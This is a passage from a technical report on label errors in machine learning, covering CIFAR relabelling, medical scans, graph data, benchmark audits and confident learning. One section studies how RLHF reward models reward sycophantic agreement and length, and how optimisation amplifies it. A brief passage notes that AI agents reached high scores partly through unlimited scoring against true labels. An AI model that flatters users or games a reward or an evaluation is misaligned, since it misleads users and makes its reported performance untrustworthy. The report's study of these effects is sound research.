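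Early stopping fails in a similar way. If the same annotators labelled the held-out images, a model that classifies these dogs as cats will agree with 60% of the labels, while one that correctly classifies them as dogs will agree with only 40%, so early stopping will favour the wrong model. A larger held-out set with the same errors would not reveal the problem, but correct labels for a few dozen dusk photographs would.

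More data and regularisation help mainly with memorisation. Additional correctly labelled images outweigh an isolated error, and dropout slows the network in fitting it. More data does not remove a regular error, because a larger collection of dusk photographs still has 60% of its dogs labelled as cats. Strong regularisation could prevent a network from learning a regular error that affects very few images, but it could equally prevent it from learning a rare class with correct labels, since nothing in the training data distinguishes the two.

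A regular error does not change the predicted class if the right label is still the most common, as it would be if annotators had labelled only 30% of the dogs as cats.

### Photographs relabelled by people

Artificial errors may differ from the ones people make. To test this, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the CIFAR training images. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time. A majority vote reduced the error rate to 9.0%. This repair was cheap, since the basic pay was three cents for ten images, or about $450 for all three sets of labels before bonuses. The remaining errors included about 240 images that all three workers had given the same wrong label.

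Wei and colleagues also built a deliberately bad set, which uses a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one. Its error rate is 40.2%, the same as for CIFAR-100, where one worker labelled each image. Some of the CIFAR-100 errors are debatable. For example, when a photograph shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

The researchers tested whether the errors depended on the features by dividing the images in each true class into five groups of similar pictures. The pattern of errors differed between groups far more than chance would explain. Many mistakes also followed class-wide patterns. Workers often confused trucks with cars, and they gave pine trees, shrews and streetcars in CIFAR-100 each a particular wrong label more often than the right one.

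Wei and colleagues then generated artificial errors that had the same class-to-class rates as the human errors but did not depend on the individual image. The table shows how much lower test accuracy was with the human errors than with the artificial ones.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, majority vote (9% wrong) | CIFAR-10, worst labels (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100 (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.4 points | 9.0 points | 1.2 points |
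| Co-teaching+, a later version of Co-teaching | 0.9 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| DivideMix | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| ELR | −0.8 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

Human errors clearly did more damage to ordinary training on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 92.9% with correct labels to 77.7% with the worst human labels. On CIFAR-100 the difference was small. Oyen and colleagues found the reverse pattern with their artificial noise, so the effect does not seem to depend on the dataset alone.

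The methods designed for noisy labels mostly coped with human errors. DivideMix reached 92.6% accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 labels and 71.1% on CIFAR-100, where ordinary training reached 55.5%. ELR, which helps keep a network's predictions close to its early ones, did slightly better with human errors than with artificial ones on CIFAR-10. A likely explanation is that most kinds of CIFAR-10 picture still had the right label more often than any single wrong one, so the pattern that networks learned first was usually correct.

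Wei and colleagues also report that networks "memorise" human errors more readily. They count an image as memorised when the network gives any class a probability above 95%, which can happen whether the network has stored the answer or learned a wrong rule. The lower accuracy on new images suggests that networks learned at least some of the human errors as rules.

### Errors made from degraded images

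*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* produces label errors by making images harder to recognise. The researchers blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded CIFAR-10 photographs, had four image models label the degraded copies, and for each image kept the label from one model chosen at random. They trained networks on the original photographs with those labels. For comparison, they used an older benchmark in which deliberately imperfect models label undegraded photographs.

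With about 20% of labels wrong, the two kinds of noise had similar effects, and Co-teaching beat ordinary training under both. With about half the labels wrong, Co-teaching still beat ordinary training on the older benchmark, by 65.8% to 63.3%. But it scored lower than ordinary training when the errors came from images with added random speckle (44.9% to 60.6%) or from low-contrast images (42.8% to 59.1%).

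In each of these two cases, the wrong labels were concentrated on a single class. Speckle made the models misclassify other images as frogs, and only 24% of the images labelled "frog" showed one. Low contrast had the same effect with cats. The share of all labels rose by 22 percentage points for frogs and 19 for cats, compared with 8 for the most inflated class on the older benchmark. If most of the images labelled "frog" are mislabelled, the wrong labels no longer look like exceptions, and their loss falls.

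It is less clear that dependence on the individual image caused the failure. By the benchmark's own measure, errors varied slightly less within each class for low-contrast images than on the older benchmark, yet Co-teaching scored 23 points lower. Class-dependent noise that gave the label "cat" to just as many other animals might have done the same damage, but the experiments did not test this. It is also hard to draw conclusions about DivideMix, because something in the setup may have been at fault. It scored about 70% even with a tenth of the labels wrong, when ordinary training scored about 85%, but it reached 95% at a similar noise rate in the tests by Wei and colleagues.

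The same benchmark includes a table of census records, with labels from five models that saw missing or distorted values. Between 15% and 26% of these labels are wrong. The researchers did not train any noise-handling methods on them, so for tables the benchmark shows only that such errors arise. (A later section compares linear and flexible models on medical records.)

### Medical scans

Ma and colleagues compared ten noise-handling methods with ordinary training on seven collections of medical images. To create feature-dependent noise, they trained a model on correct labels and used its predictions to choose a plausible wrong class for each mislabelled image. With half the labels wrong, Co-teaching finished at 86.5% on the tissue images, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training.

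This result is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers drew each image's chance of a wrong label at random, around an average of 50%, regardless of what the image showed. Only the choice of wrong class depended on the image. No recognisable kind of picture therefore had far more errors than the rest, as the dusk photographs did, and low-loss selection could still use a mostly correct pattern.

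Early stopping also helped less, raising the accuracy of ordinary training to 76.3%, compared with 93.0% under uniform noise at the same rate. The best version of the network from any point in training scored only 76.6%, so the noisy held-out labels do not explain this gap.

Rare classes caused a different failure. In a collection of skin-lesion images with 20% of labels wrong, Co-teaching scored 73.1% and ordinary training 80.0%. A network learns a rare class slowly, so even its correctly labelled images have high losses at first. Co-teaching therefore discarded all the correctly labelled images of two rare classes early in training, and never identified either class afterwards. When Ma and colleagues reduced the number of images in some tissue classes, Co-teaching's accuracy with half the labels wrong fell from 86.5% to 71.0%, while ordinary training's accuracy barely changed.

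They then tested the ten methods on three collections with real labelling errors. One contains photographs of the retina labelled by community health workers, with an expert consensus as the true label. Another contains chest X-rays with labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. The third is a larger set of retinal photographs. The methods outperformed ordinary training in only 8 of 30 comparisons, and two methods that do not select examples accounted for 6 of the 8.

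| Data and source of errors | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images, artificial | 50% | 56.5% | 86.5% |
| Skin lesions, artificial | 20% | 80.0% | 73.1% |
| Retinal photographs, community health workers | Not reported | 46.4% | 38.3% |
| Larger set of retinal photographs | Not reported | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| Chest X-rays, software reading reports | Not reported | 37.1% | 35.3% |

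Rare classes probably explain part of the poor results. Ma and colleagues modified a selection method called DISC, mainly by setting different selection thresholds for common and rare classes and by making its training less sensitive to wrong labels. Its final accuracy rose by 9 to 15 points on the three collections and exceeded that of ordinary training on all of them.

Early stopping gave mixed results with real labelling errors. For the retinal photographs labelled by health workers, it raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 46.4% to 59.4%, more than any of the ten methods achieved when stopped the same way. For the chest X-rays, the version that scored best on noisy held-out labels was 34.3% accurate, compared with 37.1% at the end of training and 43.1% at the best point. Early stopping could have lowered accuracy here because the held-out labels repeated the software's mistakes,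 but the difference between 34.3% and 37.1% is within the variation between training runs.

### Errors by a language model, and errors on ambiguous items

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, tested networks on ten graphs, which are datasets of linked items, such as research papers that cite other papers. The networks had to assign each item to a category. To produce realistic errors, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o-mini choose each item's category from its attached text. It was wrong for 25% to 58% of items, depending on the graph. They then created other kinds of noise at the same rates.

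The table gives the average accuracy over the ten graphs for GraphSAGE, a network that treats an item's own features separately from those of its neighbours.

| Source of errors | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.4% |
| Uniform noise | 69.0% |
| More errors on items whose linked neighbours have other labels | 68.7% |
| More errors on items with features unlike the rest of their class | 70.6% |
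| More errors on items that a trained model found ambiguous | 69.3% |
| Language model | 59.7% |

The language model's errors did more harm than uniform noise on nine of the ten graphs. The difference was greatest for a collection of history books, where about a third of the labels were wrong. Uniform noise lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 82.4%, while the language model's errors lowered it to 66.5%. For example, the language model filed *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" instead of "World". If a model applies the same association to every similar book, its errors follow a pattern that a network can learn from the books' descriptions.

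The three other kinds of feature-dependent noise did about as much harm as uniform noise, or slightly less. Errors on ambiguous items may do little damage because networks are already uncertain about those items and clear examples keep their correct labels. This fits earlier results from Menon and colleagues on errors in hard cases and from Oyen and colleagues on errors in clear ones. Feature dependence alone therefore does not make label noise dangerous, and the harm depends on whether the errors form a pattern that competes with the true one.

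Noise-handling methods did not solve the problem either. Kim, Kang and colleagues applied them to a simpler graph network, which averaged 51.6% under ordinary training with the language model's errors. Co-teaching lowered this to 46.7%. Of the 14 methods that ran on all ten graphs, only four improved on ordinary training of the simpler network, and none matched ordinary training of GraphSAGE. Loss also did not reliably identify the wrong labels. For GraphSAGE, ranking items by their average loss during training separated wrong from correct labels with an AUROC of only 0.60. Using the loss at the best single point in training gave 0.75, but finding that point requires true labels.

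### Larger and pretrained networks

A larger network can memorise more, but it is not necessarily less accurate. Arpit and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on MNIST with some of the data replaced by noise. They needed a larger network to reach the best accuracy on held-out digits than they did with clean data. They suggest that a larger network can fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the rest of the data. With random labels on CIFAR-10, they found no relationship between network size and held-out accuracy.

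These experiments used random errors and networks that were small by current standards. The benchmarks of feature-dependent noise mainly compare training methods, so they give little direct evidence about the effects of network size or of pretraining, in which a network first learns from other data. The theory predicts different effects for the two kinds of error. A pretrained network already groups similar pictures together, which should help it resist isolated wrong labels but also let it learn to call dogs at dusk "cats" from fewer examples. A larger network can represent q(x) more accurately, but where most of the recorded labels for a kind of image are wrong, a more accurate q(x) gives the wrong answer.

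## Human preference labels used to train language models

Chatbot developers collect many of their labels by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. These people can repeatedly make the same kind of mistake, like the annotators who mistook dogs at dusk for cats. The consequences are worse here because training can push a language model to write the kind of answers the labels wrongly favour, whereas a hospital's risk model doesn't control its patients' features.

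### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. Annotators read a request and two or more answers, and pick the best answer.
2. Developers fit a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a single number, its reward.
3. Developers train the language model to write answers that get high rewards.

The reward model normally relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in reward into a probability:

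P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A reward lead of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Fitting finds the rewards that make the annotators' choices most probable. Only differences in reward between answers to the same request affect these probabilities.

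For the last step, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal solution, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(βr),

where β is the strength of the optimisation. A weaker penalty means a larger β.

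The true label is the answer that is better by the developers' intended standard, and the recorded label is the answer the annotator chose. If annotators make random mistakes, the learned rewards move closer together but mostly keep their order. If annotators tend to pick the longer or more flattering answer regardless of quality, the reward model learns to reward length or flattery.

### Longer answers

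Early reward models gave longer answers higher scores. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and found that score correlated strongly with length.

More recent measurements show a weaker bias toward longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest length bias in human choices, and length alone could not reliably separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones. *PIKA* (2025) used a reward model to choose among five answers to each of 5,000 requests. The model chose the longest answer 30.8% of the time, versus 20% expected by chance, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.31.

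These figures do not show how much of the preference for length is an error, because a longer answer may also be better. *One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this problem by using school mathematics questions, whose answers can be short or long and still correct. An older reward model rewarded verbosity, while state-of-the-art ones sometimes overcorrected and penalised it. The test covers reward models, not annotators, but it suggests that developers can no longer assume the error favours longer answers.

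### Agreement with the user

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found matching the user's views to be among the best predictors of human choices in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparison data. Shapira and colleagues add that the preference for agreement remained after those researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

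Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured it again in three datasets, including votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose between two models' answers. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user's claim, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit endorsement). The grader also judged whether the claim was valid, since agreeing with a correct claim is not a fault. It matched the majority view of three researchers on 92% of 299 test items.

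| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of the site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment.

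Much of this preference is legitimate. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But for invalid claims about morals or relationships, where a good answer should push back, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, and at that size chance typically moves a gap by six or seven points. The Chatbot Arena gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but the true gaps in the other two datasets could easily be zero. The comparison also does not control for the answers' other qualities, so a more agreeable answer may sometimes have won because it was clearer.

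Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief. Chatbot Arena fits this, since its voters judge answers to their own questions, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to test the idea.

### How training enlarges the error

Fitting the reward model can cause some of the enlargement. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if many of the better answers in a dataset are detailed, the Bradley–Terry fit may give detail more weight even where it is irrelevant. In mathematics, a reward model that cannot determine whether a solution is correct may score it by how detailed it looks. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) likewise warns that a reward model can turn a modest correlation in its training data into a much stronger preference.

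Training with a reward model that reproduces the annotators' choices perfectly can still make a language model endorse users' mistakes more often. Suppose the starting model endorses a user's mistake in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Annotators pick the endorsing answer 55% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If all answers of each kind have the same reward, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by e^(0.20β).

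| Strength of optimisation (β) | Share of answers that endorse the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 20% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The annotators' preference is only 55% throughout.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version. When optimisation is weak, the change in any behaviour is roughly β times the covariance between that behaviour and the reward, across the starting model's answers. A model that almost never endorses a mistake therefore changes little, since training has few endorsements to reinforce. When optimisation is strong, the highest rewards matter most, so a few endorsing answers with very high rewards can increase endorsement even if the average reward favours corrections.

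They then tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a language model write N answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and fell on the others, where optimisation therefore made the answers more truthful.

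### Better labels

The cleanest repair is to replace the annotator's opinion with an automatic check. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run tests on a piece of code, and flattery doesn't affect either result. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a reward based on such a check still favours bad answers, the fault is in the check's specification, which a developer can correct. But most requests for advice or explanation can't be checked automatically.

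An expert, or an annotator with a search engine, can check whether a user's factual claim is true before choosing an answer. This should reduce errors that favour agreeing with the user more than errors that favour longer answers. Factual claims can usually be settled, but the value of extra text depends on the reader.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators and checking the balance of valid and invalid claims before training. The small gap in Community Alignment is encouraging, but it comes from comparing datasets, not from an experiment that changed only the annotators. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) keeps the existing labels and changes how much each comparison counts. It estimates how giving each comparison more weight would affect the reward model's errors on a benchmark, then retrains with weights chosen to reduce those errors. This is cheaper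 than relabelling everything, but it depends on the benchmark's labels being right.

### Adding a length term to the formula

The alternative is to keep the labels and model their error. For length, developers can add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b) + k(length of a − length of b)).

Here k is meant to capture the annotators' preference for length, and r is meant to capture quality. After fitting, developers drop the length term and train the language model on r alone. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) similarly splits the reward into a quality part and a length part.

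The comparisons cannot determine k, so k is not identifiable. For any number c, adding c × length to every answer's reward and replacing k with k − c leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because the two changes cancel. The new version therefore fits the data exactly as well as the old one.

For example, suppose that when one answer is 100 words longer than the other, people choose it 60% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.41. That lead could come entirely from the extra words improving the answer, entirely from a bias towards longer answers, or from any mix of the two, because each predicts the same 60%.

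Software will still return a value for k, but only by making a further assumption, typically that quality is unrelated to length. If better answers are in fact longer, k includes part of their quality, and dropping the term removes that part from the reward. Suppose 100 extra words add t of real quality and b of bias, both positive. The uncorrected reward overrates the longer answer by b, while removing the whole effect of length underrates it by t, so the correction helps only if t is smaller than b. This matches Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem for proxy labels, under which a feature is better left out if its proper weight (here t) is less than half its fitted weight (here t + b).

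*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) replaces the straight line with a flexible curve and reports better results on several benchmarks. A curve can describe the relationship between length and reward more accurately, but it can't show how much of that relationship is bias, because r can include a curved function of length as easily as a linear one. Measuring the bias takes outside information. Developers could pad some answers with words that add nothing and see how often annotators prefer the padded version, or have experts judge a sample of comparisons.

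A correction for agreement is easier to justify because someone can check whether the user's claim is true. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims. In the example above, subtracting 0.20 from the reward of every endorsing answer would keep endorsements at 20%. They have not tested this penalty in training. The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement, because if the detector misses subtle endorsements, training will favour those instead.

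### What length corrections achieved

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with and without a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word), repeating each setting four times. The largest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. It also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left both confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy.

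The researchers' explanation is that expressing doubt takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models tend to treat the resulting text as confident. They chose a fixed penalty, so a correction fitted to data might do less harm.

They also retested a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But this figure pools answers to different requests, whereas a language model only has to choose among answers to the same request. Within requests, all four of the newer reward models gave higher rewards to shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, this correlation was stronger than the original one, whether that had been positive or negative. A length-adjusted measure of answer quality improved in two cases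 and got worse in two. Another published correction, which removes the signal for length from inside the reward model, did better, improving results with four of the five.

Their survey of 30 published corrections for length and other biases found five that lowered quality in at least one setting. Twelve improved quality after optimisation, but their developers measured too few other biases to rule out an increase in one of them. For the remaining 13, the developers did not report quality after optimisation. The evidence that these methods can reduce a measured bias is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they improve answers.

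### Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

Some answers will be too hard for people to judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem with a small language model in the annotator's place. They trained the small model, the *supervisor*, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the *student*, on the supervisor's labels, and measured

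share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the larger model trained on correct labels.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%. Adding a term to the loss that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, even against the supervisor's label, helped greatly on the language tasks. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. (For the ChatGPT data, the "correct" labels are themselves human choices. A student that recovered the whole gap would probably recover the annotators' biases too.)

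Students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the ChatGPT comparisons often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. It had seen no example twice, so it was learning a pattern in the errors rather than memorising individual labels.

Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate to see which errors students copy. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, students quickly learned to reproduce them. When the errors were random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. In the most extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every prompt, which made it trivial to copy. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the confidence term, and from about 80% to 4.6% with it.

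In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, but Burns and colleagues caution that future models may be much better at predicting human mistakes than these students were at predicting a small model's.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a theory of this for linear students. A student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In general, no amount of unlabelled data can show which supervisor to trust, but a limited number of correct labels can. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, find that the student may not beat its supervisor, even with unlimited weak labels, if a minority group makes up a different share of the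 student's data than of the supervisor's. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved the results.

Later experiments recovered much more, usually with the help of some true labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used one set of labelled multiple-choice questions to train a filter that predicts, from the supervisor's internal activity, whether its answer is right, then applied the filter to other question sets. One student scored 73.8% before training. It scored 74.7% after training on randomly selected labels from a supervisor that scored 43.1%, and 80.9% after training on labels that passed the filter, close to the 81.2% it reached with true labels. Because the student started so far ahead of its supervisor, the random selection would have recovered 83% of the gap by Burns and colleagues' measure, even though it added less than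 one point. The filter worked less well when the format of the task changed. A similar filter for preferences would need comparisons in which someone had already established the better answer.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues worked directly on chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. A team of nine AI agents recovered 97% within five days. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a score based on the true labels each time, which a developer with only weak labels could not do.

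One of the agents' methods, a noise model, recovered 78%. It lets the supervisor's sensitivity s(x) and false positive rate f(x) vary with features such as the supervisor's confidence, and combines these rates with the larger model's own prediction of which answer is better. That prediction supplies the information about the true label that the weak labels lack. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on production data with Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from random variation. They think the larger model's predictions, at least as extracted, were too weak to correct the labels.

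## Finding wrong labels automatically and checking a sample by hand

Training only on low-loss examples excludes suspicious labels from training but leaves the wrong ones in the dataset. Correcting them requires finding them, and few organisations can afford to recheck every record. They can use a program to search for labels that look wrong, or have people check a random sample and use the results to adjust the rest. The program is cheaper and works well on isolated mistakes, but its standard for a normal label is based on the recorded labels, so it can treat a common error as normal. Checking a random sample avoids this problem, provided that the people doing it can determine the correct labels.

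### How confident learning works

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out a widely used method of automatic cleaning:

1. Split the data into four parts. Train a model on three of them, use it to predict the fourth, and repeat until every example has a prediction. Each prediction then comes from a model that never saw that example's label and so cannot have memorised it.
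2. Calculate a threshold for each class, which is the average probability that the model gives the class among examples recorded as that class.
3. Give each example a suspected true label, which is the class whose probability reaches its threshold. If several classes qualify, take the most probable. If none does, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count the examples in a table, with a row for each recorded label and a column for each suspected one. Examples whose two labels differ are suspected errors.
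5. Remove the suspected errors and train a new model on the rest, giving extra weight to classes whose members often had the wrong label.

For example, suppose the model gives photographs labelled as dogs an 80% chance of being dogs, on average. If it gives a photograph labelled as a fox an 85% chance of being a dog, the method flags the photograph as a suspected dog. Using a separate threshold for each class matters most when a class is rare. A model may never put anyone's risk of a rare disease above 50%, but the method can still flag a patient as a possible missed case if their predicted risk is above the average for recorded cases.

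MIT's *Label Errors and Confident Learning* lists having no settings to tune as an advantage of the method, but the method does rely on assumptions. Northcutt and colleagues prove that it finds all the wrong labels and no correct ones if the noise is class-dependent, each recorded label is more likely for its own class than for any other, and the model's probabilities fall on the correct side of the thresholds.

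In their main experiments, they changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at rates that depended only on the true class. The method flagged 91% of the wrong labels, and 78% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Removing the flagged examples raised test accuracy from 60.2% to 86.7%. With 70% of labels wrong, the method raised accuracy only from 27.0% to 32.4%.

### Errors in well-known test sets

Researchers usually treated test labels as correct, though they had long known that training labels contain mistakes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used model predictions to flag likely label errors in ten popular datasets of images, text and sound, using the test set where one existed. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. The workers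 saw the recorded label and the model's suggestion, and chose one, both or neither. The researchers counted an error unless at least three workers chose the recorded label.

| Dataset | Examples | Flagged | Confirmed as errors | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
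| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |

Across the ten datasets, workers confirmed about half of the errors the method flagged, and the confirmed errors averaged 3.3% of examples. A confirmed error doesn't always have a known correction. For ImageNet, a majority of workers chose the model's suggested label for 1,428 of the 2,916 errors. In the other images, workers saw both the given and suggested classes, saw neither, or could not agree.

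These figures are lower bounds because nobody had looked at the unflagged examples. The researchers then asked experts to review 934 flagged ImageNet images and 1,000 unflagged ones, chosen at random within each class. The experts found problems with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of all the images were unflagged, the researchers raised their estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to about 20%. By this count, confident learning had flagged only about a quarter of the errors. More than half of the errors it missed were images that fit both the original label and the model's suggestion, which are arguably not mistakes. Confident learning had flagged about 40% of the images for which the experts preferred the model's suggestion.

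The experts also disagreed with the workers about how to correct the labels. On the same flagged images, workers chose the model's suggestion 25% of the time and experts 18%, while experts more often chose neither the original label nor the suggestion. The workers spent about 5 seconds on each image and the experts 67. Checking quickly seems to make people too willing to accept the model's suggestion.

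Correcting the test labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. On the 1,428 images with a clear correction, however, the ranking almost reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks had learned the systematic errors in the labels. This fits the earlier argument about flexible models, but the selection of images probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers selected images whose labels differed from the predictions of another network, ResNet-50, and used those predictions as the suggested corrections. Networks that make similar predictions, such as the smaller ResNet-18, were therefore bound to do well.

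*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors the method flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match well with those that people recognise.

### Corrected benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

More recent audits have found much higher error rates in some tests of language models, perhaps because harder questions are harder to label correctly. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examined two benchmarks for translating English into formal logic and found errors in about 42% of the items checked in each. Leading language models scored 11 to 23 points higher against the corrected answers.

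In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several language models attempted it eight times, and another group of experts made the decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. They could not establish whether the question and answer were valid for the remaining 689, so more than a quarter of the labels were still in doubt after the review. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

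*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a 2025 project by Gema and colleagues in which experts relabelled questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and model scores changed. It also describes a 2020 project that used disagreement between models to choose which examples to check in a benchmark called TACRED, and that added a control sample. A control sample is worth adding because it takes little extra work and can show how many errors the search misses.

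*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects a benchmark of questions about long documents but does not audit a random sample of them. Its corrections come from questions where one system's confident answer disagreed with the answer key. This is an efficient way to find wrong keys, but it leaves the benchmark's overall error rate unknown. The paper acknowledges this and notes that a uniform random audit would establish the rate.

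### What the method does at the two clinics

At clinics A and B, from the start of the report, label errors depend on the inputs. Suppose the clinic is the model's only input. With 10,000 patients at each clinic, the model learns the recorded rates and gives every patient at A a 9% chance of a positive record and every patient at B a 6.75% chance.

There are 900 recorded positives at A and 675 at B, so the threshold for "positive" is

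(900 × 0.09 + 675 × 0.0675) / 1,575 = 0.080.

The same calculation for the recorded negatives gives a threshold of 0.921. Patients at A have a probability of 0.09 of being positive, which reaches the positive threshold, but their probability of 0.91 of being negative is below the negative threshold. At B, only the probability of being negative (0.9325) reaches its threshold, since the probability of being positive is 0.0675. The method therefore treats everyone at A as likely to have the disease and everyone at B as likely not to have it.

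| Records | Number | Suspected true label | Flagged | Actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, negative | 9,100 | Positive | Yes | 100 |
| Clinic A, positive | 900 | Positive | No | 0 |
| Clinic B, negative | 9,325 | Negative | No | 825 |
| Clinic B, positive | 675 | Negative | Yes | 0 |

Only 1% of the flagged labels are wrong, compared with 4.6% of all labels, so checking the same number of records at random would find more errors. If an analyst removed the flagged records, only positives would remain at A and only negatives at B. A new model trained on the remaining records would estimate the risk as 100% at A and 0% at B.

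The published software, Cleanlab, partly guards against this. Its last step removes a flag if the model's prediction is close to the recorded label. That should remove the flags from the 9,100 negatives at A, since the model gives each a 91% chance of being negative. But it should leave the 675 flags at B, which are all on correctly diagnosed patients. Deleting those patients' records would reduce the predicted risk at B to zero.

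No method could find individual errors when the clinic is the only input. Better inputs help, but they don't solve the problem. Suppose the model also has a test result that reveals exactly who is ill. It gives ill patients a 90% chance of a positive record at A and a 45% chance at B, and the positive threshold rises to 0.71. The method correctly flags all 100 missed cases at A but none of the 825 at B, because 45% is below the threshold.

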